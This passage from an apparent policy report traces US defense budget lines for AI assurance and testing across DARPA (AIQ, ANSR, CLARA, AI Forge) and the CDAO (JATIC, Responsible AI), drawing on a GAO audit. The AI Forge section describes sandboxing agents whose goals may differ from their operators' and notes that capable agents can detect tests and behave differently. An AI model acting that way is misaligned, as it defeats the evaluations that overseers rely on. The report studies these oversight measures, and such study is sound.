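Applied research is harder to compare. It rose from $1.52 billion to $2.08 billion in one year, an increase of $563 million. The reconciliation law accounts for $344.5 million of that. About $54 million more reflects a low starting point, because that much had left the old lines during fiscal 2025, probably in large part for small-business research. Growth in ordinary appropriations explains the remaining $165 million, so attributing the whole 37 percent rise to a new interest in applied research would overstate it by a factor of three.

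The Department of War's fiscal 2026 R-1 lists $336.5 million for command, control and communications in fiscal 2025, the last year of the old series. The next year's R-1 lists $591.0 million for the same line and year. It doesn't explain the extra $254.5 million, which is nearly all of the difference between DARPA's enacted and actual totals for that year. The line had $337.5 million in fiscal 2024, so the higher figure looks like a one-time addition and a poor base for measuring later changes.

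DARPA's total also leaves out a Golden Dome line, 0603159D8Z, which the R-1 lists under the separate missile defense fund. That line has $697.7 million in fiscal 2026 and a request of $174.3 million for fiscal 2027, all of it dependent on reconciliation laws. Including it changes DARPA's fiscal 2027 budget from a 5 percent increase to a 5 percent decrease.

### DARPA's reasons, and a partial map

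Neither edition of the R-1 has a *crosswalk*, a table that matches each old line or project with its successor. Nor does either edition restate a past year's amounts under the new numbers, which would give the old and new series a year in common. The fiscal 2026 edition, where the new lines first appear, lists amounts for 2024 and 2025 only under the old numbers and for 2026 only under the new ones.

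DARPA's reasons for the changes are available mainly through HigherGov's summaries of the fiscal 2026 justification book. HigherGov's *Tactical Technology* attributes that line's move to "an organizational shift to better align with evolving defense priorities." HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes a realignment meant to streamline innovation and speed the transfer of technology to users. These reasons could apply to nearly any reorganization, and they don't explain why DARPA drew the new boundaries where it did or why it needed to change thirteen lines in the same year.

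*DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), by an analyst at the defense market research firm Forecast International, partly maps the renumbering. It traces the old Network-Centric Warfare line to two projects in DARPA Advanced Technology Development. The fiscal 2026 request is $445.3 million for DAT-01, "Advanced Systems," and $974.0 million for DAT-06.

This map appears incomplete. Congress gave Network-Centric Warfare $866.5 million for fiscal 2025, while DARPA requested $1.42 billion for the two new projects together. Either DARPA planned to expand the work by almost two thirds, or money from other old lines went into the same projects. Sensor Technology is a likely source of that money, since HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes work elsewhere in the line on maritime surveillance and advanced sensing.

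DAT-06 is entirely classified, as its predecessor NET-06 was, but the R-1 includes its funds in an ordinary program element with an unclassified title rather than in the rows titled "Classified Programs." The project made up 56 percent of that line's $1.6 billion request for fiscal 2026 and a fifth of DARPA's whole request. A keyword search would miss any AI assurance work inside DAT-06, so an analyst who treats the full line as searchable will overestimate how much of DARPA's budget the search covers.

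### Building a crosswalk from program names

Amounts can't link the old and new lines when no year appears under both, but program names can. A DARPA program usually lasts several years and keeps its name, so a program that was under way in 2025 should turn up somewhere in the fiscal 2026 book. The work goes in four steps:

1. List every program entry in the old lines, with its project code and its fiscal 2025 amount. The fiscal 2026 book is the best source, because it still describes the old lines and sometimes states where their work will go.
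2. Search the new lines for the same names, including both the acronym and the full title.
3. Compare descriptions for programs that have no match, since an entry may have a new name and nearly the same text.
4. Add up the matched amounts for each pair of lines. If much more money leaves an old line than arrives in its supposed successor, some programs have ended or gone elsewhere.

In DARPA's basic research, for example, the old project CCS-02, which once contained GARD, has the same title as project EMR-01 in the new line, "Math and Computer Sciences." HigherGov's summaries of the two projects share two program names, the Young Faculty Award and Advanced Research Concepts. Other programs match by description. The old project had Intrinsic Cognitive Security, which protects users of mixed-reality headsets from attacks on their perception, and the new one has an unnamed effort on "mixed reality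 user protection." E-BOSS, a program on lists of software components, corresponds to an effort on an "enhanced software bill of materials."

These matches leave little doubt that most of CCS-02 became EMR-01. HigherGov's summary of the new line omits most of the program names, so an exact search for "E-BOSS" would fail there even if DARPA's own book still has the name.

The table extends the method to the lines most relevant to AI. It gives the basis for each match, because some matches are much better supported than others.

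| Old line or project | Likely successor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0601101E, CCS-02, Math and Computer Sciences | 0601122E, EMR-01 | Same title, shared program names, similar descriptions |
| 0601101E, ES-02, Beyond Scaling Sciences | 0601122E, EMR-02 | Both fund a university and industry consortium on microelectronics |
| 0601101E, MS-01, Materials Sciences | 0601122E, EMR-03 | Same title and research themes |
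| 0602702E, Tactical Technology | 0602023E | HigherGov reports the transfer |
| 0602115E and part of 0602715E | 0602024E | Biomedical and biological subject matter |
| 0602303E, Information & Communications Technology | Mostly 0602025E | Amounts, by elimination |
| 0603739E and 0603760E | 0603469E, at least in part | Electronics and command-and-control subject matter |
| 0603766E, Network-Centric Warfare Technology | 0603467E, DAT-01 and DAT-06 | Forecast International's account |

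The row for 0602303E matters most because that line included Assured Autonomy and later AI programs. It had $353.0 million in fiscal 2025. Two of the new applied research lines, "Access and Awareness" and "Effects," had a combined $119.0 million in fiscal 2026, and "Access and Awareness" also had to cover Tactical Technology. HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance* describes a third line, for biological materials and medical technology, which is an unlikely place for information technology. The remaining line is "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics." At least $234 million of the old line's money must have moved there, moved to biomedical research, left applied research altogether, or ended.

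HigherGov's summary of 0602303E is consistent with this, linking the move of many of the line's efforts to priorities in "supply chain, logistics, and operational technology integration." If the inference is right, much of DARPA's applied AI research is now in a line whose title suggests manufacturing and supply. The line is the largest in DARPA's fiscal 2027 request, with about a third of the agency's budget, so readers can learn almost nothing about AI spending from its total.

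The match for Advanced Enabling Technologies fails the fourth step. The two old lines, for electronics and for command and control, had $494.4 million in enacted fiscal 2025 funds. The request for the new line was only $345.6 million, even though HigherGov lists cyber work in that line too. Some of the old money must have gone to another line or to programs that were finishing.

The new projects also include support costs that a research tally should leave out. EMR-07 and AET-07 pay for contractors, security, networks and outreach. To subtract such projects, one needs their amounts from the R-2 exhibits, which is another reason to count program entries rather than whole lines.

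### Where AIQ, ANSR and CLARA fit

Three current DARPA programs try to replace trust in test scores with stronger evidence about AI systems, and each takes a different route.

Artificial Intelligence Quantified, or AIQ, looks for mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. Ordinary statistics already gives a limited one. Suppose testers show a truck recognizer *n* images, chosen at random from the conditions in which a drone will fly, and it labels a fraction *p̂* of them correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives a lower limit for its true accuracy *p* on images of that kind:

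*p* ≥ *p̂* − √( ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n* ), with confidence 1 − *δ*.

If the recognizer gets 960 of 1,000 images right, its true accuracy is at least 92.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. The larger difficulty is that the test images must come from the same source as the real ones. If all the test images show farmland, the formula gives no guarantee about accuracy over snow or about recognizing boats. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, because people use them for tasks that no tester listed. AIQ aims to develop mathematics that supports claims about a whole class of problems from evidence on some of them. A useful result would have to state which classes it covers, and its guarantee would depend on the assumption that a new mission falls into one of them.

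ANSR, the program on combining learning with symbolic reasoning, changes the system's design so that engineers have less to guarantee. In such a design, a neural network turns a drone's camera images into symbols, such as "building, 40 meters ahead." A separate component applies written rules to the symbols, such as "stay at least 10 meters from every building." Engineers can prove that this component always follows the rules. The drone can then break the distance rule only when the network misperceives its surroundings, so a violation is no more likely than a perception error.

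Rules can also catch some of the network's mistakes. If the network reports a truck on a church roof, a rule about where trucks can stand can prompt the system to check again. But the rules can't keep the drone from hitting a building that the network fails to detect. The proof confines the uncertainty to the network but doesn't remove it, so testers still need the kind of evidence AIQ seeks.

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a program DARPA announced in 2026, joins machine learning to *automated reasoning*, software that derives conclusions from facts and rules by explicit logical steps. For example, a system that plans a resupply route might use one trained model to estimate from photographs how much weight a bridge can bear, and another to predict the weather. The reasoning software would combine their outputs with regulations on loads and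 driving hours, then produce a route and the chain of steps that led to it, so that an officer who doubts the route can check each step.

Two problems make this difficult. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, so designers have to restrict the logic or accept slow answers. A valid chain of reasoning can also start from a false premise. If the model overestimates how much weight the bridge can hold, the truck will fall through even if every later step is correct.

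Like ANSR, SABER, which assesses the operational security of AI systems, probably belonged to the old project IT-04.

HigherGov's list of that project's work also includes "quantification of generative AI capabilities," which fits AIQ. IT-04 belonged to 0602303E, so by the elimination above these programs are probably in 0602025E now. They could also be in basic research, because HigherGov's summary of EMR-01 lists "AI assurance" as a subject, though it doesn't name a program. This is especially plausible for AIQ, which emphasizes mathematics. The same summary mentions "scalable AI reasoning," the nearest match for CLARA. But it summarizes a book that DARPA released in June 2025, months before it announced CLARA, so the phrase may refer to something else. The placement of all four programs in the fiscal 2026 and 2027 books is unconfirmed.

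The advanced technology lines also include relevant work. Forecast International lists measurement and benchmarks for autonomous systems, including "autonomy readiness levels," among the opportunities for companies in DARPA Advanced Technology Development. Deciding whether an autonomous vehicle is ready for a task is close to the definition of test and evaluation. In Advanced Enabling Technologies, the cyber project AET-03 demonstrates software development with formal methods, which prove mathematically that code meets its specification. This is assurance work, but most of the code involved probably contains no AI.

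### AI Forge

Among DARPA's programs, AI Forge is the closest to civilian research on AI safety. It originated in *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House policy document of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Its civilian partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. In January 2026 the program held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement of June 1, presented the resulting 15 research challenges in the three areas. The partners will revisit the challenges every six months.

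The program's research agenda, also titled *AI Forge*, makes the case that the government should pay for this research. National security users need AI that can operate where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise, and pass strict certification. The agenda argues that companies underfund these problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. This argument is stronger for some challenges than for others. Companies have little reason to work on AI that moves between classification levels, but they have a clear interest in stopping their own agents from misbehaving.

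*Interpretability* means making an AI system's behavior understandable to people. One challenge is telling cause from correlation. Researchers may find that a certain pattern of activity appears inside a network whenever it reports a truck. To show that the pattern causes the report, they have to change the pattern and see whether the report changes too. The agenda asks for causal methods reliable enough for an operator to predict how a model will behave under stress. Another challenge is failures that emerge only after a long series of steps, in systems whose internals the investigator can't see. This is a practical concern for a department that buys models from companies, since a vendor may provide access to a model without its internals. The agenda also warns about automated explanations that sound fluent but don't reflect what the model did.

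In civilian safety research, *AI control* usually means precautions that prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to get around them. DARPA defines it more broadly as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent," which includes much of what civilian researchers call alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. One challenge is to build models that recognize the limits of their own competence and stop to ask for help. Another is to create a verifiable record of every component in a system, including code and training data that other AI systems produced.

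The sandboxing challenge uses the term in its narrower civilian sense, a restricted environment that limits what software can read, change or send. Under the agenda, researchers should assume that the AI agent inside may have goals that differ from its operator's. Checking every action in advance would be too slow, so researchers might require prior approval only for high-stakes actions and check samples of the rest afterward. A related challenge is to intervene while the agent is running, such as by removing its access to a tool or altering its internal activity to correct its behavior.

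The last control challenge returns to the assurance case that Assured Autonomy tried to build, and calls for evaluations that predict how an agent will perform in real use. According to the agenda, current benchmarks do this poorly, partly because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and behave differently. If so, a larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't help, and the statistical guarantee described above would also fail, because behavior in the test would no longer be a fair sample of behavior in the field. The agenda favors tests in which evaluators change the situation rather than only watch.

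*Adversarial robustness* covers the same subject as the earlier GARD program. The goal in the launch announcement is AI that keeps working as intended under "deliberate attack from a thinking adversary."

*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, calls DARPA's AI Forge program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. DARPA puts more weight on adoption. According to the program's web page, *AI Forge*, DARPA will test the hypothesis that this research will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster. The two aims are compatible as long as a negative result can delay a deployment, but the program's documents don't discuss whether it can.

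#### How the program works and how far it has got

Universities do the research in Project Ventures, which last up to a year. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that accompanied the launch, DARPA expected several awards a year, each from $750,000 to $3 million or more. It asked universities to accept shared intellectual property, preferably under open-source licenses, and to describe how quickly they could sign a subcontract. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

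Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum that connects universities, companies and agencies. GovSignals, which operates the forum's website, describes the procedure in *About AI Forge*. A university submits one five-page abstract on one challenge. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day," then chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each. After twelve months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council. The first round limited each project to $1.5 million, including overhead. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately and leave that cost out of the total.

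Nearly 130 universities and other institutions answered the request for information. In late August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges, no active projects and no published results. The site's answers to applicants refer to the first round's budget limit in the past tense, so that call for abstracts had probably closed. New calls are due about every six months, which would put the second one in early 2027. AI Forge so far consists of a detailed research agenda and a selection process, and nobody can judge its research until the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

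#### What it costs and who pays

DARPA and its partners have not given a total budget in any of these documents, but the size of the awards allows a rough estimate. Ten projects at the first round's limit would cost $15 million, plus computing and Riverside Research's own costs. That would be a little under 4 percent of the fiscal 2027 request for Emerging Opportunities, about the same share that GARD had of its own budget line.

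The only clue to which budget line funds the program is HigherGov's summary of the old Defense Research Sciences line, which lists "AI FORGE" among the programs in CCS-02. If this is the same program, the crosswalk places it in EMR-01, under Emerging Opportunities (0601122E). A basic research line would fit, since the request for information describes the work as fundamental research at universities.

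The program's placement is unconfirmed because the department released the fiscal 2026 book on June 30, 2025, and the White House didn't publish the Action Plan until July. DARPA may already have been preparing the program, in which case the plan endorsed an existing idea, or it may have reused the name of an earlier, different effort. Readers can check the placement in the R-2A for EMR-01 in the fiscal 2027 book, because by then the program had its present partners and its three research areas.

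Even a confirmed DARPA budget line might not cover the forum's whole cost. The forum's website lists thirteen government sponsors, including NSF, CAISI, the CDAO, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, but doesn't show which contribute money. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum that will "identify, fund and manage" research but gives no amount. Any NSF or CAISI contribution would come from a civilian appropriation and would not appear in the R-1.

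Award records will have a similar gap because Riverside Research signs the subcontracts, so the universities' shares will appear in USAspending only in subaward reports, if at all. A search by DARPA office may also fail because the Information Processing Techniques Office issued the request for information, while the Information Innovation Office issued the call for GARD.

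## The Chief Digital and AI Office: assurance work inside large development lines

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon office in charge of getting the armed forces to adopt data and AI. It took over part of GARD's work and is one of AI Forge's sponsors. Its own assurance work is closer to daily practice than DARPA's. It provides guidance for testers and shared test software, and helps evaluate particular programs. This work is hard to find because the same budget lines also pay for cloud computing, data platforms and commercial AI models.

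The office's predecessor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department created in 2018 under its chief information officer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center was to coordinate Pentagon AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to create a successor that would report directly to the deputy secretary. Steve Feinberg, who now holds that post, moved the CDAO down a level in August 2025, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

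Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint AI Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority." Supporters expected the move to bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield sooner. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office work much more quickly, though he was describing his own organization.

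The under secretary for research and engineering also oversees the office for developmental testing, which published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Two offices under one official therefore issue guidance on testing AI.

The department calls much of this work *Responsible AI*, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided it into 64 lines of effort. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the CDAO provides the policy and guidance, while the military services and defense agencies implement most of it. The services and agencies also have to find the people and resources, so part of the cost falls in Army, Navy and Air Force budget lines that never mention the CDAO.

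The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. Under a January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI must use models without vendor policies that might limit lawful military uses. A search for the term may now return rules about buying models as well as work on whether they function.

### How a tester should proceed

The CDAO's Assessment and Assurance staff described their work in a set of slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024). They aim for "justified confidence" that AI systems meet their requirements. They write mainly for working testers and want someone with no background in machine learning to be able to get 80 to 90 percent of the way to a good test.

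The guidance consists of four frameworks, each covering a larger part of a system than the last. For the truck-spotting drone, a tester would start with the *AI model* alone, running it on labeled images and measuring the kinds of performance that matter for the mission. A missed truck and a false alarm have different consequences, so the tester reports them separately instead of giving one accuracy figure. The tester also documents the images so that others can judge which missions the results apply to.

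*Systems integration* comes next. The tester checks that an intruder can't tamper with the model and that it works with the other components. The same recognizer may fail on the drone because the onboard processor is too slow or the camera compresses its images.

*Human systems integration* concerns the people who use the output. Operators may stop looking at the video if they trust the recognizer too much, or ignore correct warnings if they trust it too little. The tester can check for these problems by comparing operators' decisions with and without the software. The staff consider this especially important for generative AI, where the person and the model need to be evaluated together.

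The last framework covers *operational testing* and calls for realistic adversaries. A good model score can't replace such testing, because an enemy may hide its trucks under trees.

CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* adds questions for organizations to answer about themselves, including whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability. For the drone, a unit might decide before deployment to stop using the recognizer if false alarms exceed two an hour for a week. A limit like this is easier to agree on before people depend on the software.

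#### Why testers need spare data

The slides also list lessons from real programs. The most useful is about keeping test data separate from training data. The staff warn that testers "will almost certainly get" this "wrong the first time" and recommend saving some data for later.

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a recognizer, each with a true accuracy of 90 percent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will typically score almost 92 percent. The company can then report that score in good faith, even though the recognizer's true accuracy is 90 percent. Real versions of one model tend to share errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the remedy is still to test the chosen version on images that were not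 used to choose it.

The staff also found that a program's first metrics are usually wrong and that testers have to keep revising them. This can make fair testing harder, because a program that can change its metrics after seeing the results can choose the ones that make its system look good. Recording each change and the reason for it would help, as would applying the new metric to the saved data.

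Testing also has to continue after deployment. Each time developers retrain a model, the new version needs another test, so assurance becomes a recurring cost.

### Shared test tools

The CDAO's main test software comes from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC. The slides quote a report that found programs were paying for their own test resources but wanted support from the department. JATIC provides a common set of Python tools so that each program doesn't have to build its own.

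The main technical idea is a shared format for models, data and metrics. If an Army truck recognizer and a Navy ship recognizer both use it, testers can run the same robustness test on each without rewriting it. They can also repeat the test automatically whenever a developer retrains a model.

The tools cover most steps of a model test. For the drone, a tester could use Terminus to split the images so that the test set includes every kind of truck. RealLabel flags images that people may have labeled incorrectly. The Natural Robustness Toolkit simulates realistic changes in the images, such as those from a different camera, so the tester can see where accuracy starts to fall. To test a model against deliberate attacks, JATIC uses Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, both of which DARPA supported through GARD. Gradient turns the results into a PowerPoint report.

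JATIC covers only the first of the four frameworks, testing the model alone, and it began with tests for software that classifies images or locates objects in them. Starting there was sensible because many programs can use the same image test. But a tool that tests image models by blurring photographs can't be used to check whether a chatbot invents facts in an intelligence summary.

The slides don't give the number of programs that used JATIC, the faults it found, or any decision to delay a system because of a test. This information would be better evidence of JATIC's value than the number of tools.

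The slides help trace the spending because they name the developers, including IBM, Kitware, MIT and MORSE Corp. An analyst can search for these names in federal award records and then look for JATIC in the descriptions. But not every tool's full cost should count as CDAO spending. Several tools existed as free software before JATIC adopted them, and counting Armory in full would double-count money listed under GARD.

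### Which lines belong to the office

Three lines in the fiscal 2027 R-1 have the CDAO in their titles, but by 2027 only one of them has any money. Three other lines may fund much of the office's work. The 2026 figures below include reconciliation money, and the 2027 figures include the mandatory request.

| Line | Title | Fiscal 2025, $ million | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Fiscal 2027 request, $ million |
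|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0604123D8Z | CDAO – Dem/Val Activities | 330.3 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| 0604124D8Z | CDAO – MIP | 10.3 | – | – |
| 0606135D8Z | CDAO Activities | 8.9 | – | – |
| 0604133D8Z | Alpha-1 Development Activities | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| 0604122D8Z | JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |
| 0608140D8Z | Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities – Software Pilot Program | – | 387.2 | 481.8 |

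"Dem/Val" stands for demonstration and validation, and "MIP" for the Military Intelligence Program. An analyst who searches for the office's name will find a 97 percent cut, from $349.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $11.2 million in the 2027 request. The six lines together grow fivefold, from $811 million to $4.07 billion. Neither figure measures the CDAO's budget well, because the first leaves out money that moved to other lines and the second may include money that other offices control.

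The Department of War's R-1 lists the owner of all six lines only as the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The evidence that the CDAO runs them varies by line.

Among the budget lines that don't carry the office's name, Alpha-1 has the best evidence of a link to the office. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, which summarizes the fiscal 2025 entry for the office's largest line, describes Alpha-1 as a service the CDAO used to support AI development across the department. But HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, which covers the fiscal 2026 entry, lists the CDAO as one of several partners in a newer project, AI & Autonomy Enterprise Enablers, so other organizations may control part of the money.

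The CDAO probably runs at least part of the software line, 0608140D8Z, but the only evidence is the timing, the amount and the title. The line first received money in fiscal 2026, the same year the CDAO's largest line lost $316.2 million. That older line had paid for Advana, a platform that collects and analyzes data from across the department. Advana fits the new line's title, "Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities," and the budget activity for software pilots suits a product that needs constant updates.

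Of the six lines, the command-and-control line is the one the CDAO is least certain to manage. The office has led experiments in sharing data among commands, so it is a plausible manager for some of the work. But assigning the whole line to the CDAO on that basis would more than double the office's apparent budget, because the request for this line is larger than the requests for the other five combined. Readers can confirm the manager of each line in the R-2 exhibits.

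Press figures can add to the confusion. In *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, Martin (2025) put the office's fiscal 2025 budget at $139.9 million. That is less than half of what the three lines bearing the office's name received, and it doesn't match any combination of the six lines. The figure may refer to a different account or to only some of the office's work.

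### Where the assurance work went

The smallest of the three CDAO lines, 0606135D8Z, was the closest to a budget line for AI assurance. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* describes how the line supported the Responsible AI Division, including its toolkit for developers and an online portal for assurance tools. The division also produced templates for *model cards*, short documents that record a model's purpose, the data that went into it and where it performs poorly. It also supported a *red teaming* program, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

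This line had $12.4 million in fiscal 2023 and $13.0 million in 2024. Congress provided $9.3 million for 2025, and the department requested nothing for 2026. The lack of a 2026 request is poor evidence that the work stopped, because HigherGov reports that the department was consolidating and realigning the Responsible AI money. HigherGov doesn't name the new line, but Alpha-1 is the most likely one because its fiscal 2026 summary lists Responsible AI as an aim.

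The test tools seem to have moved in the same way. In the fiscal 2025 summary, "frameworks for AI testing and evaluation" are part of AI/ML Scaffolding, a project in the CDAO's largest line. A year later, the "creation of testing and evaluation tools" is part of Alpha-1. These phrases come from HigherGov and may differ from the wording in the budget books.

| Budget book | Line | Work on testing or assurance, as HigherGov summarizes it | Request for the whole line, $ million | Amount for testing |
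|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 0604123D8Z | Frameworks for AI testing and evaluation | 371.8 | Not given |
| Fiscal 2026 | 0604133D8Z | Creation of testing and evaluation tools | 582.6 | Not given |
| Fiscal 2026 | 0606135D8Z | Tools for assurance, safety and performance testing | 0 | Not given |

JATIC, the CDAO's best-known test program, doesn't appear by name in any of these summaries. The name may appear in the R-2A exhibits, which are more detailed.

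#### What one clause can support

An analyst can claim that Alpha-1's fiscal 2026 plans included test tools and that the whole line received $645.9 million. The tools' cost could be almost any share of that. At 1 percent, it would be $6.5 million, less than the Responsible AI line had in 2025. At 10 percent, it would be $64.6 million, more than Assured Autonomy's combined budget for its first three years.

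The line's growth also doesn't show whether the budget for the test tools has stayed the same or become much larger. Alpha-1's fiscal 2027 request is 30 times its 2025 amount, but HigherGov's summary attributes much of the expansion to other work. That work includes buying access to generative AI models, labeling data, and providing cloud computing to commands overseas, including a service that supports operations in Ukraine.

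Nothing suggests that assurance costs rise in step with spending on cloud computers, so a percentage from the older lines is a poor basis for estimating Alpha-1's assurance spending. The Responsible AI line had 2.6 percent of the money in the three CDAO lines in fiscal 2025, and the same share of Alpha-1's 2027 request would be $37.5 million. A table of AI assurance spending should list Alpha-1 as "includes testing, amount not stated" and leave it out of the sum. The total can include the $8.9 million that the Responsible AI line had in 2025, with a note that it also paid for policy work and committees.

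No line in the R-1 has "AI assurance" in its title. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that commands usually buy AI software with operation and maintenance money, which is outside the research budget. His company sells such software and would gain from the extra funding he proposes. He also notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum made assurance one of four pillars of national security AI policy.

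### From a request to money the office can spend

Funding can change substantially after the department requests it, as it did for Alpha-1. HigherGov puts the fiscal 2026 request at $582.6 million. Congress enacted $395.9 million in ordinary appropriations, and the department planned to add $250.0 million from the 2025 reconciliation law, for a total of $645.9 million.

Congress may have cut the line or increased it, depending on whether the request included reconciliation money. If the full $582.6 million was for ordinary appropriations, Congress cut it by about a third. If $250.0 million of it was reconciliation money, the ordinary request was $332.6 million, and Congress added $63.3 million. The June 2025 edition of the Department of War's R-1 is the document to check before calling the change a cut.

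The reasons for a funding change usually appear in the committee reports. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill and publish a report with it, often with a short explanation beside each amount they add or remove. The Senate committee published its report, *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026*, on July 31, 2025. The amounts in these reports are proposals, and the two committees often disagree. The final amounts are in the table that accompanies the law. For fiscal 2026, that law was Public Law 119-75, which the president signed on February 3, 2026, four months after the fiscal year began.

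The table in the explanatory statement may still not match the R-1. OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide*, a page from a public database of budget documents, records that the law provided $35.249 billion for the defense-wide account. Section 8151 of the same law cut that by $238 million, to $35.011 billion. The R-1's enacted column adds up to the lower figure, so its amounts for individual lines already include the cut. If the department spread the cut evenly, Alpha-1 lost about $2.7 million. An analyst comparing the two tables could mistake that difference for a decision about AI.

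The department can change amounts again during the year through *reprogramming*, which moves money from one purpose to another within an account. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) lists the approved amounts that serve as the starting point. Moves above a set threshold generally need approval from the congressional defense committees. For fiscal 2026 the threshold for research money was $15 million, according to the explanatory statement on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website. The department can usually make smaller moves without prior approval, although separate rules cover starting new programs and ending existing ones.

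The threshold is small for Alpha-1 but larger than the whole Responsible AI line, which never had more than $13.0 million in a year. The committees also generally track research money by program element. If managers moved $5 million from test tools to cloud computing inside Alpha-1, the line's total would stay the same and no reprogramming request would show the change. The only public sign might be a lower amount for testing in the next year's R-2A, if that exhibit lists testing separately.

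Money set aside for small-business research explains some of the other changes. The Responsible AI line fell from $9.262 million enacted for fiscal 2025 to $8.923 million in the later column of actuals. That is a drop of 3.66 percent, and federal law reserved 3.65 percent of outside research funding for small businesses, so the reduction probably had nothing to do with Responsible AI. Alpha-1 fell by 9 percent in the same year, from $53.3 million to $48.5 million, so something else must have reduced it too.

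Even a column marked "enacted" can be misleading. HigherGov's history of the CDAO's largest line lists $615.2 million as the enacted amount for fiscal 2024, but that number was almost certainly a placeholder. HigherGov's page from the year before lists exactly the same amount as the request. The "enacted" figure comes from a budget that the department released in early March 2024, and Congress didn't finish that year's defense appropriations until later that month.

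#### The fiscal 2027 request in December 2026

None of Alpha-1's $1.47 billion request is final. About $500 million of it, or 34 percent, is mandatory money that depends on a new reconciliation law. Mandatory money makes up a smaller share of the department's whole request, about 24 percent (Department of War, 2026). The Senate committee's plan to move some mandatory requests into ordinary appropriations could preserve part of the $500 million.

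Without any mandatory money, Alpha-1's request would be $969.8 million, still about 50 percent more than its 2026 total. Alpha-1 didn't have that money in early December either, because the department was still on stopgap funding. Under stopgap laws, programs normally continue at about the previous year's rate and can't start new work. The requests for the command-and-control and software lines contain no mandatory money, so they depend only on the regular appropriations bill.

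### Three of ten posts

In October 2026, GAO reported on how well the CDAO was carrying out its Responsible AI duties. The main staffing finding was that, by February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions for this work (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

GAO also looked at the Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department are supposed to solve shared problems. The council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the audit. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during those months. For example, while the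 Air Force was setting up its own oversight, it had trouble learning what others were doing.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address its shortage of Responsible AI staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, Bot Mutiny reports. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that the department hasn't always acted on recommendations it agreed with.

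The budget lines don't show these problems. The Responsible AI line had $8.9 million in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025). The division it supported was responsible for chairing the council, but the council didn't meet for most of that year. An analyst with only the R-1 might assume that all of the program's work was going ahead.

Research lines mostly pay for contracts, laboratories and software. The salaries of civil servants in the Secretary's offices usually come from operation and maintenance, so a vacant post may not change a research line. A contractor can run the truck recognizer through every JATIC tool and deliver a report, but a government official still has to judge whether the images were realistic and whether the error rate is acceptable. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, or 126 for each filled Responsible AI post, though the services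 handle most of the individual cases.

The staffing figure covers only the Responsible AI positions, and the CDAO may have had other testers, as well as contractors. Slow hiring or resignations can leave posts empty, so the vacancies don't prove that leaders had lost interest. The count is ten months old, and the office may have hired people since.

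## The test offices: program elements with "test" in their names

Testing is easier to find in the budget than assurance. At least twenty lines in the fiscal 2027 R-1 have some form of the word "test" in their titles. An analyst might treat their total, or its growth, as a measure of how much the department spends on testing AI.

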